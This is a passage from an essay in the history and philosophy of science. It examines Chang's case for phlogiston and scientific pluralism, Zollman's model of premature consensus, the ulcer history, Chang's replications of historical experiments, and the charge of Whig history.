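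The objection weakens Blumenthal and Ladyman's point about the new compounds that Lavoisier's system predicted after 1787, because most chemists were soon working within that system. It does less to weaken their comparison of the theories as they stood in 1790, since able chemists were still working on phlogiston during the 1780s.

A field with one paradigm may also overlook that paradigm's faults. *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (Chang 2024) examines letters in which the philosopher Paul Feyerabend made this point to Kuhn after reading a draft of Kuhn's best-known book. Kuhn held that detailed work within one paradigm is particularly effective at revealing where it fails. Feyerabend answered that such work reveals only some kinds of failure. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. He argued that thermodynamics alone would not have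 shown physicists that this motion was a problem for it, and that they found out by developing a rival, the kinetic theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. Chang allows that one could dispute the history but finds the general point plausible.

### A model of premature agreement

In "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), the philosopher Kevin Zollman presented a simple model of how a community can settle on the wrong option. He adapted a problem from statistics in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines that pay out at different rates and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. The researchers in his model choose between two methods, and they learn how often a method works only from people who use it.

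Each researcher begins with a rough estimate of how often each method succeeds. In every round, all of them use the method they currently think better, and nobody tries the other just to learn about it. They then see their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with, and adjust their estimates before the next round by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Zollman defended the short-sighted choice of method as realistic, because tenure, grants and prizes reward present success and each researcher would rather leave the exploring to somebody else.

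A small example shows what can go wrong. Everyone knows that method A succeeds half the time. Method B succeeds 60% of the time, but nobody knows this. Anna and Carla start by estimating B's success rate at 60%, as if each had seen it succeed in three trials out of five. Ben and David start at 40%, as if each had seen two successes in five. So Anna and Carla use B, while Ben and David use A.

In the first round, Carla gets six successes in ten trials, the number expected from B. Anna gets only three. Three or fewer successes will happen about once in eighteen times. To update, each researcher adds the new successes and trials to the old ones. If all four see all the results, each adds nine successes in twenty trials, and Anna's estimate becomes (3 + 9)/(5 + 20), or 48%. The table compares this with a ring, where the four see only their two neighbours' results and Anna and Carla are on opposite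 sides.

| Researcher | Estimate of B at the start | After round 1, if all share results | After round 1, in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3/5 = 60% | 12/25 = 48% | 6/15 = 40% |
| Ben | 2/5 = 40% | 11/25 = 44% | 11/25 = 44% |
| Carla | 3/5 = 60% | 12/25 = 48% | 9/15 = 60% |
| David | 2/5 = 40% | 11/25 = 44% | 11/25 = 44% |

With full sharing, all four now rate B below 50%, so they all use A. Since nobody is testing B any more, their estimates of it never change again. They have given up the better method because of one bad batch of ten trials, although each of them reasoned correctly from the evidence.

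In the ring, Carla never hears of Anna's bad luck and keeps using B. If B continues to succeed six times in ten, her neighbours Ben and David raise their estimates to 51% after the third round and switch to B. Anna sees their results and returns to B after the fourth round.

Zollman ran thousands of rounds of a more elaborate version on a computer. He compared groups arranged in a ring, a wheel (a ring plus one person at the centre connected to everyone) and a fully connected network, in which everyone sees everything. Groups in the ring found the better method most often and those in the fully connected network least often, though well-connected groups agreed sooner. He also tested every possible network of up to six people, and networks with more connections did worse on average.

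Stubbornness can protect a group too. Researchers who start out as confident as if they had already seen thousands of trials barely change their estimates after one bad batch. Zollman found that full sharing worked best in such groups. But when he made researchers both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which he counted as a failure. He concluded that a field benefits from "transient diversity", a period of disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test both methods and then ends. On this view, Priestley's refusal to give up phlogiston could have helped chemistry even if his reasons were poor, as long as he kept producing results that others could use.

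### How often would this happen?

The success rates of the two methods in Zollman's simulations were only a tenth of a percentage point apart. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran his earlier, simpler model with a wider range of numbers and found that the ring's advantage often disappeared. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials a round, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time and the worse one 50%, and it was gone when the better method's rate was 52.5%.

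Community size also mattered. With 100 scientists, and the two methods as close in quality as in Zollman's model, the fully connected network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring found it in all of them. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected network, and few people would wait a hundred times as long to remove an error rate of less than 1%.

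Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are nearly equal. They doubt that anyone knows which real communities are in this position, though they mention two experiments with some evidence for a similar effect. They also re-examine a later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which researchers sometimes try the method they think worse. The ring did better when researchers did this 5% of the time, but the fully connected network did better when the rate was 35%. Scientists can therefore share everything and still avoid settling too early if enough of them keep testing the less popular option.

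However, Wu and O'Connor (2022) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps scientists from agreeing too soon can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

Chemistry in the 1780s met some of the conditions for Zollman's result. A fairly small group did the important experiments, and in 1784 Cavendish's theory and Lavoisier's explained many of the same facts equally well. But the researchers in Zollman's model learn about a method only by using it, whereas a single chemical experiment could test both theories. Kirwan and Priestley, for instance, had to answer the gun-barrel experiment, and they kept receiving evidence about phlogiston whichever theory most chemists preferred. The model fits better where only one side was asking a question, such as why burning fuel gives out light. If nobody studied that question, more experiments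 on weights would not answer it.

### Bacteria in the stomach

Zollman's historical example is the stomach ulcer. For decades doctors suspected two main causes, acid and bacteria. Two bacteriologists proposed a bacterial cause in 1875, and several researchers saw spiral bacteria in human and animal stomachs before 1900. Doctors first relieved the symptoms with antacids in 1915. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. He attributed the earlier sightings to contamination. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, give the number of subjects as 1,180, a fifth of them healthy.

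Palmer missed the bacteria because of how he stained the tissue. Spiral bacteria show up well under a silver stain, which laboratories at the time used mainly for nerve tissue. Zollman says Palmer used a Gram stain, the routine dye for classifying bacteria, while Radomski and colleagues say he used hematoxylin and eosin, a general stain for tissue. They agree that his stain was unsuitable. Palmer could have known this, because he cited a 1940 paper by Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron, who had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the choice of stain.

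A few doctors still treated ulcers as an infection. John Lykoudis in Greece gave his patients antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities fined him. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren, who did use a silver stain, saw the bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall linked them to ulcers, but colleagues who trusted Palmer's result were unconvinced. Marshall then drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other laboratories eventually confirmed the findings, and Warren and Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. The bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause of ulcers.

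In Zollman's account, each doctor behaved reasonably. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, but too many people believed it at once, and doctors used an inferior treatment for thirty years.

Radomski and colleagues think Palmer's study cannot have had this effect, because there was hardly any research left for it to stop. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language articles on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed the text of 162. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the string "acid". The search missed work in other languages and anything the database had mislabelled, but a thriving research programme would probably still have shown up in more of the articles.

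The bacterial theory seems to have faded earlier, for several reasons. One researcher had blamed a common gut bacterium, and another had blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but other researchers could not reproduce either result. From 1943 surgeons treated ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, which appeared to work. Many doctors blamed stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. Others thought that several causes acted together, so researchers never faced the simple choice between two methods described in Zollman's model.

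The ulcer case is therefore a poor example of information spreading too fast. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a better example will be easy to find. Communities seldom abandon a superior theory, because some scientists usually keep defending it. A widely read mistake also reaches more people who might notice it, but the researchers in Zollman's model never criticize one another's methods.

The bacterial theory of peptic ulcers is still a good example of premature abandonment. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer argue that it was worth pursuing in the 1950s, because its supporters could have answered each of the main objections with methods they already had, such as the silver stain. Doctors had seen two versions of the theory fail, each based on the wrong microbe, and gave up on bacteria in general. The chemists who dropped phlogiston had more evidence. By 1791 they had tried several very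 different versions of the theory, and nobody has identified a test they neglected that was as simple as the silver stain.

### Chang's remedy

Chang's answer to premature abandonment is pluralism, a commitment to keep several systems of practice going in the same field. A system of practice is a coherent set of activities aimed at gaining knowledge and reaching certain other aims. It is broader than a theory because it also includes instruments, ways of measuring and the problems people think worth solving. Lavoisier's system, for example, included his balances and the new chemical names as well as his beliefs about oxygen.

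Chang's main reason for pluralism is modesty, since he thinks the world is so complex that people are better off approaching it in more than one way. He also compares science to a liberal democracy, where pluralism is a central value. The comparison is less persuasive, because citizens are entitled to their opinions whether or not those opinions lead to knowledge.

As Kusch reports, Chang divides the benefits into those that come from merely tolerating other systems and those that come from interacting with them:

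| Benefit | What it means |
|---|---|
| **From toleration** | |
| Hedging bets | If one system fails, the field has others |
| Dividing the work | Different systems suit different problems, as classical and quantum mechanics do |
| Serving different aims | No single system meets every need or value |
| Multiple satisfaction | Having several good accounts of the same thing is valuable in itself |
| **From interaction** | |
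| Integration | Scientists combine what different systems have learned |
| Co-optation | One side uses the other's results, as Lavoisier used Priestley's |
| Competition | Rivals push each other to do better |

Zollman's model supports only the first of these. In the model, one method is better, and the community succeeds when everyone adopts it. Chang doesn't expect any system to be best at everything, so he thinks complete agreement can itself be a loss. A reader could accept all of Zollman's results and still think chemists were right to settle on oxygen once they had given phlogiston a fair test.

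Kuhn defends a single paradigm on the grounds that scientists get further when they concentrate. If they argue endlessly about fundamentals, as he thought the early Greek philosophers did, they never get down to detailed work. Chang replies that each group can concentrate on its own system, and can even believe that the others are wrong, as long as it does not suppress them. Scientists need protection to work this way, but they do not need a monopoly over the field. Chang cites the long rivalry between physicists who took light to be particles and those who took it to be waves. Both groups learned a great deal, and quantum mechanics eventually replaced both theories.

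To benefit from interaction, scientists must also take their rivals seriously enough to learn from them. Feyerabend's example was classical physics, where the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism led to special relativity.

### Electrochemistry without agreement

Chang's best example in *Is Water H2O?* is nineteenth-century electrochemistry, which began with Carlisle and Nicholson's puzzle about why the electrolysis of water releases hydrogen and oxygen at separate wires. Ritter answered that water is an element. In 1806 Theodor Grotthuss proposed a rival explanation, in which particles of water form a chain between the wires. The hydrogen of each particle joins the oxygen of the next, so only the two ends of the chain release gas.

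Researchers also disagreed for decades about what drives a battery. Volta's followers thought it was the contact between two different metals, and their opponents thought it was the chemical reactions inside. Davy used batteries to isolate sodium and potassium, and Faraday found the laws that Helmholtz later built on. Researchers could make this progress without agreeing on how the current passes through the liquid.

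In 1857 the physicist Rudolf Clausius inferred that a few molecules in a solution are always broken up already, because solutions conduct even under a very weak electric force. If the current had to pull whole molecules apart, a solution would not conduct until the force was strong enough to break them. Around the same time Johann Wilhelm Hittorf found that the positive and negative parts of a dissolved salt move at different speeds. In the 1870s Friedrich Kohlrausch showed that in a dilute solution each kind of ion contributes separately to how well the liquid conducts.

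The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius brought these findings together in the 1880s. He proposed that much of a dissolved salt has already split into ions before anyone switches on a current. The current then only has to move the ions, and separate reactions at the two wires release the gases. He also drew on work outside electrochemistry showing that common salt lowers the freezing point of water nearly twice as much as the same number of sugar molecules, as it should if each unit of salt splits in two.

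This history shows that a field can flourish for most of a century without agreeing on its basic theory. Exchange between rivals can also be useful, as when Clausius found the new idea by working out what was wrong with an old one.

The episode gives less support to continuing work on a defeated system. Most of the researchers involved agreed that water is a compound, used the same kinds of apparatus and trusted one another's measurements. They disagreed about mechanisms, much as Lavoisier's allies disagreed about heat and acids. Ritter's theory was the closest to phlogiston, and Arrhenius's theory did not depend on it. Most chemists adopted Arrhenius's theory once it had proved successful, so the episode looks more like Zollman's temporary disagreement than the lasting pluralism that Chang recommends.

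### Who would pay for it?

Because money and researchers are limited, no field can study every worthwhile question. Chang accepts this and agrees that it is reasonable to set priorities, but he insists that neglecting a question still means losing knowledge. He thinks democracies already know how to divide resources among competing interests, imperfectly but reasonably. This addresses only who should decide and leaves open how much a field should spend on a system that most of its members have rejected.

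A field can lose few successes by letting a small minority pursue a rejected idea. Suppose 100 researchers make one trial each, and one method succeeds 60% of the time while another succeeds 50% of the time. If they all use the better method, they can expect 60 successes. If ten of them use the other, they can expect 59. That is a small loss for the chance to discover that the majority has chosen wrongly. The loss grows if the second method is much worse or if the field pursues more rejected ideas. If the field assigned ten of its 100 researchers to each of ten discarded theories, nobody would be left to work on the theory it accepts. Pluralists therefore need a way to choose which discarded ideas are worth pursuing.

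Tolerating an idea takes far fewer resources than funding it. A journal could have printed Lykoudis's results without paying for his research, and the Greek authorities could have left him alone. The German chemists who shunned Wiegleb and Westrumb would have lost little by continuing to read and answer them. Chang's case for pluralism is strongest when it is limited to this kind of toleration, though Davy's case suggests that toleration might not have saved phlogiston.

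### Was there a phlogiston system to keep?

Kusch argues that phlogiston chemistry was never a system in Chang's sense, so chemists had no such system to keep going. Stahl, the French chemists of the early eighteenth century, and Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley had different aims and did different kinds of experiments. Kusch cites Frederic Holmes, who thought that Priestley's phlogiston had so little to do with Stahl's that the Chemical Revolution was a contest between two new research programmes. Kusch also cites John Stewart, who found that British chemists had developed a new phlogiston that they could measure and obtain by decomposing substances. Earlier French chemists had connected phlogiston with heat and a principle of sulphur.

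Chang's definition requires a system to be coherent, and these practices were not coherent when taken together. Kusch therefore thinks Chang has no right to call them versions of one system. He also objects that Chang compares Lavoisier's system with "the best versions" of the phlogiston system without explaining how to tell which are best.

Chang could reply that chemistry should have kept several small phlogiston systems instead of one large one. In his article on Feyerabend, Chang allows that a single person can count as the limiting case of a small community, so Cavendish's work and Priestley's might each qualify as a system. This would answer the complaint about coherence if each chemist's own work was coherent, which is doubtful in Cavendish's case.

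Chang defends the supporters of phlogiston against the charge of contradicting one another by judging each theory on its own. This makes his wider argument harder to sustain, because he then has to count each theory's successes separately too. Cavendish could account for the weights in the lead experiment, Hutton connected fuel with sunlight, and Ritter connected the two gases with electricity. No chemist held all these views together, and some of them conflict, so no single version of the theory offered everything that Chang thinks chemistry lost.

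## What is complementary science, and what has it recovered?

Pluralism does little for research that scientists dropped two centuries ago, though it might protect research they are about to drop. Chang proposes that historians and philosophers of science take up the long-abandoned research themselves, and he calls this complementary science. Chang (2004) set out the programme at the end of *Inventing Temperature*, a history of the thermometer, and he has since tried it out in the laboratory.

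### Why specialists leave questions aside

Chang begins with a disagreement in which he thinks both sides were right. Kuhn defended work within a single paradigm, while the philosopher Karl Popper thought that such closed-mindedness endangered science and civilization.

A chemist measuring the heat of a reaction cannot keep asking whether thermometers really measure temperature. The chemist has to trust the instrument and ignore ideas that would undermine that trust. Chang considers this as reasonable as setting priorities when money is short, but he thinks science loses knowledge in both cases.

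Chang compares specialist science to capitalism, which is very productive but needs a welfare system to look after what it neglects. Complementary science would work alongside the specialists without telling them what to do. A historian can reopen an old question without claiming that the specialists were wrong to close it.

One of the three tasks Chang gives the programme is critical awareness, which means knowing how strong the grounds for an accepted belief are. For example, early thermometers containing mercury, alcohol or air gave different readings between the fixed points. To find out which fluid expanded evenly with temperature, scientists would have needed to know the true temperature already. The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault partly solved this problem in the nineteenth century by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. This ruled out most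 fluids, but it could not prove that any of the remaining ones was correct. Learning this history helps people understand what a temperature reading means, although it doesn't change any measurement.

The other tasks are recovery, which brings back forgotten facts and ideas, and extension, which uses them to find something new. Chang offers two examples of extension. The physicist Ernst Mach studied the history of mechanics, decided that Newton's absolute space was unnecessary, and so helped Einstein towards relativity. Martin Rudwick borrowed methods from Cuvier, an opponent of evolution, to work out how extinct shellfish had lived. Their success shows that history can be useful to science, but because both men were trained scientists, it does not show that historians can do the science themselves.

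Chang uses "knowledge" broadly. He argues that knowledge exists only when people have it, so passing an old fact on to new people creates knowledge. This is plausible for a fact that everyone alive has forgotten, but less so for one that one profession uses every day and others have never heard of.

### Repeating an old experiment

Historians repeated old experiments before Chang did, usually to understand the past. Otto Sibum, for example, rebuilt the paddle wheel Joule used to measure how much heat a given amount of work produces, and learned what skills the experiment required. This is called historical replication, in which the experimenter recreates the original conditions as closely as possible.

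Chang mostly does physical replication, which aims to produce the same phenomenon by any convenient means. He is happy to use modern materials and considers it an advantage if they differ from the originals. An effect that appears with different equipment is less likely to be a quirk of one apparatus. A failed physical replication is harder to interpret, because the old report may have been wrong or the new equipment may lack something that mattered.

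### Water that does not boil at 100 degrees

While writing about thermometers, Chang kept finding reports that pure water boils at different temperatures even under normal atmospheric pressure. In the 1750s George Adams, an instrument-maker to King George III, marked a thermometer with two boiling points, "begins to boyle" at about 204°F (96°C) and "water boyles vehemently" at 212°F (100°C). In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee under Cavendish to recommend how makers should fix the points on their scales.

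One member was De Luc, whom Chang lists among the die-hard supporters of phlogiston. De Luc reasoned that the water touching the bottom of a heated vessel must be hotter than the rest. To bring all the water to one temperature, he heated it slowly in a narrow-necked flask standing in hot oil. It boiled irregularly, in large and sometimes explosive bubbles, at up to 103°C. He then removed the dissolved air by shaking a sealed flask of water for four weeks, putting it down only to sleep, do business in town or use both hands. This water reached 112.2°C before it boiled off explosively.

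Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported in the 1810s that water boils at a higher temperature in glass than in metal. In 1842 François Marcet heated water past 105°C in a glass vessel treated with hot sulphuric acid. Others competed to go higher, and in 1869 Georg Krebs reached an estimated 200°C.

In *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, Chang (2007) describes testing several of these reports in the chemistry department of University College London. He boiled distilled water in vessels of different materials and found that the boiling temperature varied by about three degrees. Instead of shaking a flask for four weeks, he boiled the water for a while in a loosely covered pot, poured it carefully into a long-necked flask and boiled it again, which took about half an hour. After the flask had cooled slightly, he warmed it in a bath of graphite at about 250°C. Often nothing visible happened for a long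 time, and then the water exploded.

| Conditions | Earlier result | Chang's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vessels | 101.2°C in glass, 100°C in metal (Gay-Lussac) | About 102°C in a ceramic mug |
| Water-repellent surface | 99.7°C in glass coated with sulphur (Marcet) | Below 99°C in a Teflon-coated pan |
| Slow heating in a narrow-necked flask | Up to 103°C (De Luc) | 103–104°C |
| Slow heating after removing dissolved air | 112.2°C (De Luc) | 108–109°C |

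The explanation lies in how bubbles form. Surface tension squeezes a small bubble, so the steam inside must push harder than the atmosphere does. For a round bubble,

extra pressure = 2γ / r

where γ is the surface tension of the water and r is the radius of the bubble. If the radius is a hundredth of a millimetre, the extra pressure is about 12% of an atmosphere, and steam reaches that pressure only at about 103°C. A bubble a tenth of that size needs about 122°C.

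Bubbles therefore start most easily in scratches and pits that already hold a little gas. Smooth glass has few of them, while a water-repellent surface traps gas well. Removing the dissolved air leaves less gas to start a bubble. Water can also boil while a thermometer in it shows less than 100°C, because the bubbles form in the hotter layer at the bottom. In 2007 Chang still did not understand exactly how dissolved air has such a large effect.

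Specialists already knew much of this, although it had dropped out of general education. Engineers who study heat transfer had a theory of it and had done many experiments, as Chang learned from two chemists partway through his own. Chemists add small rough stones called boiling chips to prevent water from overheating. Physicists have heated tiny drops of water well past Krebs's 200°C. But Chang had studied physics at university without hearing of it, and one textbook he consulted said that overheating happens only when water heats rapidly, the opposite of what he and De Luc saw.

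Some textbook writers know that the boiling point varies but give the fixed figure because the curriculum requires it. Chang (2010) reports this in *How Historical Experiments Can Improve Scientific Knowledge and Science Education*, drawing on research by Catherine Radtka.

A fixed boiling point works well enough for making thermometers because ordinary water contains plenty of air and ordinary vessels are slightly rough, so the water seldom overheats much. Lecture slides from NYU quote Cavendish's advice to hang the thermometer in the steam rather than dip it in the water.

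### Can a mirror reflect cold?

In Geneva, Marc-Auguste Pictet placed two concave metal mirrors facing each other, with a sensitive thermometer at the focus of one. When he put a hot object at the focus of the other mirror, the thermometer began to rise at once. This suggested that hot bodies send out rays of heat, which the mirrors collect. Then he replaced the hot object with a flask of snow, and the thermometer immediately began to fall.

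In *Who Cares about the History of Science?*, Chang describes the controversy that followed Pictet's publication of this result in 1791. Rumford concluded that cold bodies send out "frigorific rays", which actively cool whatever they strike. He thought heat was a kind of vibration, so the slow vibrations of a cold body could slow those of a warmer one.

Modern physics explains the cooling with only one kind of ray. Pierre Prevost, also of Geneva, proposed in 1791 that every body gives off heat rays and absorbs them from its surroundings, whatever its temperature. A black surface at 20°C gives off about 419 watts per square metre, and one at 0°C gives off about 316. The mirrors replace some of the radiation the thermometer would have received from the warm room with weaker radiation from the snow. The thermometer still gives off as much as before but receives less, so it cools.

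James Evans and Brian Popp repeated the experiment in 1985, using bent cardboard covered with aluminium foil for mirrors. They reported that most physicists are surprised when they first see it, but they did not treat it as evidence that cold is anything more than a lack of heat. In March 2003 Chang searched three citation indexes and found only two articles that cited theirs, a single-paragraph letter and his own article.

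Chang believes that most specialists no longer recognize the phenomenon because it does not fit their idea of cold. That reason seems unlikely. Physicists had forgotten a striking demonstration, but they had kept Prevost's theory, which predicts the phenomenon, and the same effect makes people feel chilly beside a cold window.

Rumford's theory would be a more ambitious recovery. Chang suggests developing it to see how far it would go, and has proposed variations on Rumford's experiments, but had not carried them out as of 2010. The theory would have to predict something Prevost's does not. Rumford thought rays from the same snow would warm a body colder than the snow, but Prevost's theory predicts that too.

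### Silver trees and dissolving gold

Most of Chang's later experiments come from the early history of electrochemistry. In one, he repeated a two-hundred-year-old experiment by Charles Sylvester. He put a copper wire into a solution of silver nitrate, and silver crystals grew outwards from it like the branches of a tree. It is the kind of reaction that Bergman had used to compare the phlogiston in metals. Chemists now describe the reaction as a transfer of electrons:

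2Ag⁺ + Cu → 2Ag + Cu²⁺

The experiment was never lost. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Watch silver crystals grow in this captivating experiment* gives teachers instructions for showing it to a class. Chang is interested in whether Sylvester's explanation was sound and, if not, what a better one would be. One puzzle is that new silver settles on the tips of the branches, some distance from the copper that supplies the electrons. The Royal Society of Chemistry explains that each silver ion takes an electron from the silver crystal, which draws one from the copper. It warns that students may wrongly imagine the silver ions colliding with the copper. So chemists already have at least an outline of the explanation Chang is asking for.

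The result of the gold experiment is more plausibly a new discovery. While following up his work on early batteries, Chang passed a current through salt water, using a gold wire as the positive electrode. Gold doesn't normally dissolve in salt water, but this wire did when the voltage was between roughly 2 and 3.5 volts. Chang presents this as a discovery he made by extending a historical experiment.

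Chemists already knew the underlying reaction:

Au + 4Cl⁻ → AuCl₄⁻ + 3e⁻

Chloride ions from the salt bind to the gold and make it easier to dissolve. On the standard scale of electrode voltages, gold dissolves to form bare ions at about 1.5 volts, but with chloride it dissolves at about 1.0. (The whole apparatus needs a higher voltage because it must also drive the reaction at the other electrode.) Refiners have used this effect since the nineteenth century in the Wohlwill process, in which a current dissolves impure gold in an acidic chloride solution and deposits pure gold at the other electrode. At higher voltages a thin oxide film can protect the gold, which may be why Chang saw the effect only within a certain range of voltages. The exact range in ordinary salt water could still be a new finding, but it would be a small addition to known chemistry.

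### How does a battery work?

Chang's longest investigation began with an experiment that William Hyde Wollaston published in 1801. Zinc in dilute acid gives off hydrogen bubbles, while silver in the same acid gives off none. If the two metals touch, bubbles come off the silver as well. Chang repeated this with zinc and copper wires in hydrochloric acid, in a laboratory lent by the electrochemist Daren Caruana. None of the chemists he had met had done the experiment before he showed it to them.

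In modern terms, zinc leaves electrons behind in the metal as it dissolves. Some of them cross to the copper, where they combine with hydrogen ions from the acid to make hydrogen gas. Two metals with a conducting liquid between them also form the cell in Volta's battery, so Chang could measure the current.

In a typical trial the current was 13 milliamperes. When he put about twenty times as much zinc into the acid, many more bubbles formed on the zinc but the current did not increase. When he increased the copper by a similar amount, the current rose to 97 milliamperes. He concluded that the bubbling on the zinc has little to do with the current, which depends on how easily electrons can leave the copper.

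This simple experiment is instructive, but corrosion engineers know the effect well. They avoid joining a small piece of a reactive metal to a large piece of copper, because the large copper surface draws so much current that the reactive metal corrodes quickly.

Another of Chang's inferences is doubtful. When he used gold instead of copper, far more hydrogen came off the gold than off the zinc. He took this as evidence that contact between the metals pulls electrons across, as Volta's theory would suggest. But hydrogen forms much more readily on gold than on zinc, so electrons arriving at the gold would produce more bubbles even without such a pull.

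Chang also got a result he could not explain. The voltage of his zinc and copper cell was highest, at 0.99 volts, in acid about as weak as vinegar. In acid of up to 10% concentration it was usually between 0.62 and 0.75 volts, although the current was larger.

In his more recent work, Chang asks why textbooks say so little about Volta's cell. In *The Challenge of Everyday Science*, he points out that they usually explain a different one, which John Frederic Daniell invented in the 1830s. In Daniell's cell each metal sits in its own solution, while in Volta's both share a single liquid, which at first contains no ions of either metal. The usual explanation of Daniell's cell relies on those ions, so it can't simply be applied to Volta's. Chang identifies four nineteenth-century systems of battery science and argues that the ordinary dry battery does not fit easily into any of them, because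 its inventors developed it by trial and adjustment.

In *Dead or “undead”?*, Chang follows Volta's idea of a contact potential, a voltage that arises where two different metals touch. Scientists rejected Volta's theory of batteries, but they have repeatedly returned to this part of it. Physicists can measure the contact potential, so Volta was right that it exists. However, contact alone cannot supply energy indefinitely, and a battery's energy comes from its chemical reactions.

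In *Electrolysis*, Chang, Duncan and colleagues (2020) surveyed how school and university textbooks in English and Korean explain what happens when a current passes through water or a salt solution, and compared the explanations critically, drawing on the nineteenth-century debates. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Hasok Chang* reports that he is completing a book, *How Does A Battery Work?*, and lists a 2024 talk on the subject subtitled "Complementary Electro-chemistry".

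The battery work is the part of the programme most relevant to phlogiston, because it concerns the electron transfers that Lewis compared to phlogistication. Its clearest results so far are about how chemists explain batteries and what they leave out when teaching, so it is better evidence that the programme raises critical awareness than that it recovers lost facts.

### Who has taken up the programme?

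In *The Tory Interpretation of History*, a review of *Is Water H2O?*, Gordin (2014) called Chang the initiator of complementary science and, as far as Gordin knew, still its only practitioner. That was a little harsh even then, because Chang's student Alexandra Sinclair had already repeated an early nineteenth-century experiment in which zinc coated with mercury produced a good current without giving off bubbles. Two specialists in chemistry education from Korea later joined the textbook survey.

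Other people also repeat historical experiments, usually for different reasons. Hagendijk and colleagues compare Chang with Peter Heering, who uses old experiments mainly to teach students how science works. Chang hopes these experiments will also recover lost knowledge and give students a sense of wonder. Gordin considers teaching one of the main goals of complementary science, and it may be where the programme has most to offer. A student can test the boiling point of water with a few vessels and a thermometer, and find that a textbook fact is only roughly true.

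The programme has had less success with research scientists. In 2020 Chang admitted that he had not yet persuaded many electrochemists to take his questions seriously, though he thought the questions could still be useful research topics. The American Physical Society gave him its prize for the history of physics in 2021, but an award for historical work doesn't show that scientists use it in the laboratory.

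It is hard to know how much this matters. Chang's argument implies that specialists will ignore such questions because they have good reasons to concentrate on others, so their indifference does not show that the questions are worthless. But if their interest would support the programme and their indifference cannot count against it, their reaction is a poor test. A better test is whether complementary science has found anything that specialists had not already seen or could not already explain. By that standard its record is modest. Engineers already understood boiling, Prevost's theory explained the snow experiment, schoolteachers grew silver trees, and refiners dissolved gold in chloride solutions.

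Chang has worked mostly in his spare time, with simple equipment and little money, which could explain the small number of results. A few people working part-time for two decades would not produce much in any field. It is still unclear whether more effort would produce many more results.

### Why theories are harder to recover

Complementary science has so far recovered only experiments. Chang thinks experiments are easier to revive than theories because people can see a phenomenon for themselves. With a theory, they have to trust their own judgement over that of experts who believe their predecessors rejected it for good reasons.

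A simpler difficulty is that a recovered experiment usually fits current science once somebody thinks it through, so it gives no reason to bring back the theory that first explained it. For example, the thermometer would cool in front of the snow even if there were no frigorific rays.

Chang still wants to try developing abandoned theories further. He notes that Kuhn defended several of them as coherent but never suggested doing this. Historians say it is not their job, and scientists see no point in working on theories they consider wrong. Chang thinks complementary scientists could do this work because they have no duty to agree with current opinion.

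Chang suggests that phlogiston theory could still help people understand the phenomena it once explained well, much as physicists still use Newton's mechanics. But physicists keep Newton's mechanics because it makes accurate predictions and they know where it fails. Nobody has worked out comparable limits for phlogiston theory or used it to predict a result that chemists did not expect. Chang explains his own battery experiments with electrons and ions, and no one has revived phlogiston as a working theory.

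## Does Chang judge the past by present-day standards?

Most of Chang's evidence for what chemistry lost comes from sciences that did not exist in 1790. Odling and Lewis could compare phlogiston to energy and electrons only because physicists had since discovered both. Historians of science distrust this kind of reasoning and call it "Whig" history. As Jardine notes in *Whigs and Stories* (2003), the historian Herbert Butterfield took the word from the English political party and applied it to present-centred history in 1931. Butterfield thought that studying the past with one eye on the present led to every other sin a historian can commit.

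The word has since become a common insult. The biologist Ernst Mayr (1990) complained that no two people seemed to use it in exactly the same way, and that some historians had stopped evaluating the past at all for fear of being called Whiggish. According to Gordin, there is no surer way to dismiss a paper in the history of science than to point out its Whiggish parts.

### What a consistent Whig would say about phlogiston

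In "We Have Never Been Whiggish (About Phlogiston)" (2009), Chang distinguished Whig history from a cruder approach he calls triumphalism. A triumphalist sides with whoever won the dispute, while a Whig believes that science progresses and so gives past scientists credit for whatever later science has kept. The two usually reach the same judgment, but they differ when the winner was wrong about something important or the loser was right.

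Lavoisier prevailed over the defenders of phlogiston, but later chemists abandoned his theories of heat and acids. A consistent Whig historian, who judges the past by present-day knowledge, should fault him for both theories and recognize phlogiston as a precursor of the free electrons in metals. Chang considers histories that scorn phlogiston triumphalist because they do neither. Gordin reports that Chang wears an actual "Whiggish hat" in lectures to show students that he is playing a part.

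Chang gives the example of a plaque in Leeds, outside the chapel where Priestley was minister, that calls him the discoverer of oxygen. Lavoisier would have claimed that discovery for himself, and Priestley thought he had found dephlogisticated air. The plaque is Whig history because it leaves out Priestley's own ideas and credits him with making a gas that later chemists recognized. Chang still finds it useful, because people who have heard that Lavoisier discovered oxygen take notice when they learn that a defender of phlogiston made it first and told Lavoisier about it.

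This is a good reply to histories that list only phlogiston's failures. But Kusch also quotes Chang as saying that the two theories were "equally wrong, from the modern point of view", and a consistent Whig would disagree. Chemists still count oxygen, hydrogen and the metals as elements and water as a compound, as Lavoisier did. Cavendish's 1784 theory treated water as a simple substance, and Kirwan looked for hydrogen in every metal.

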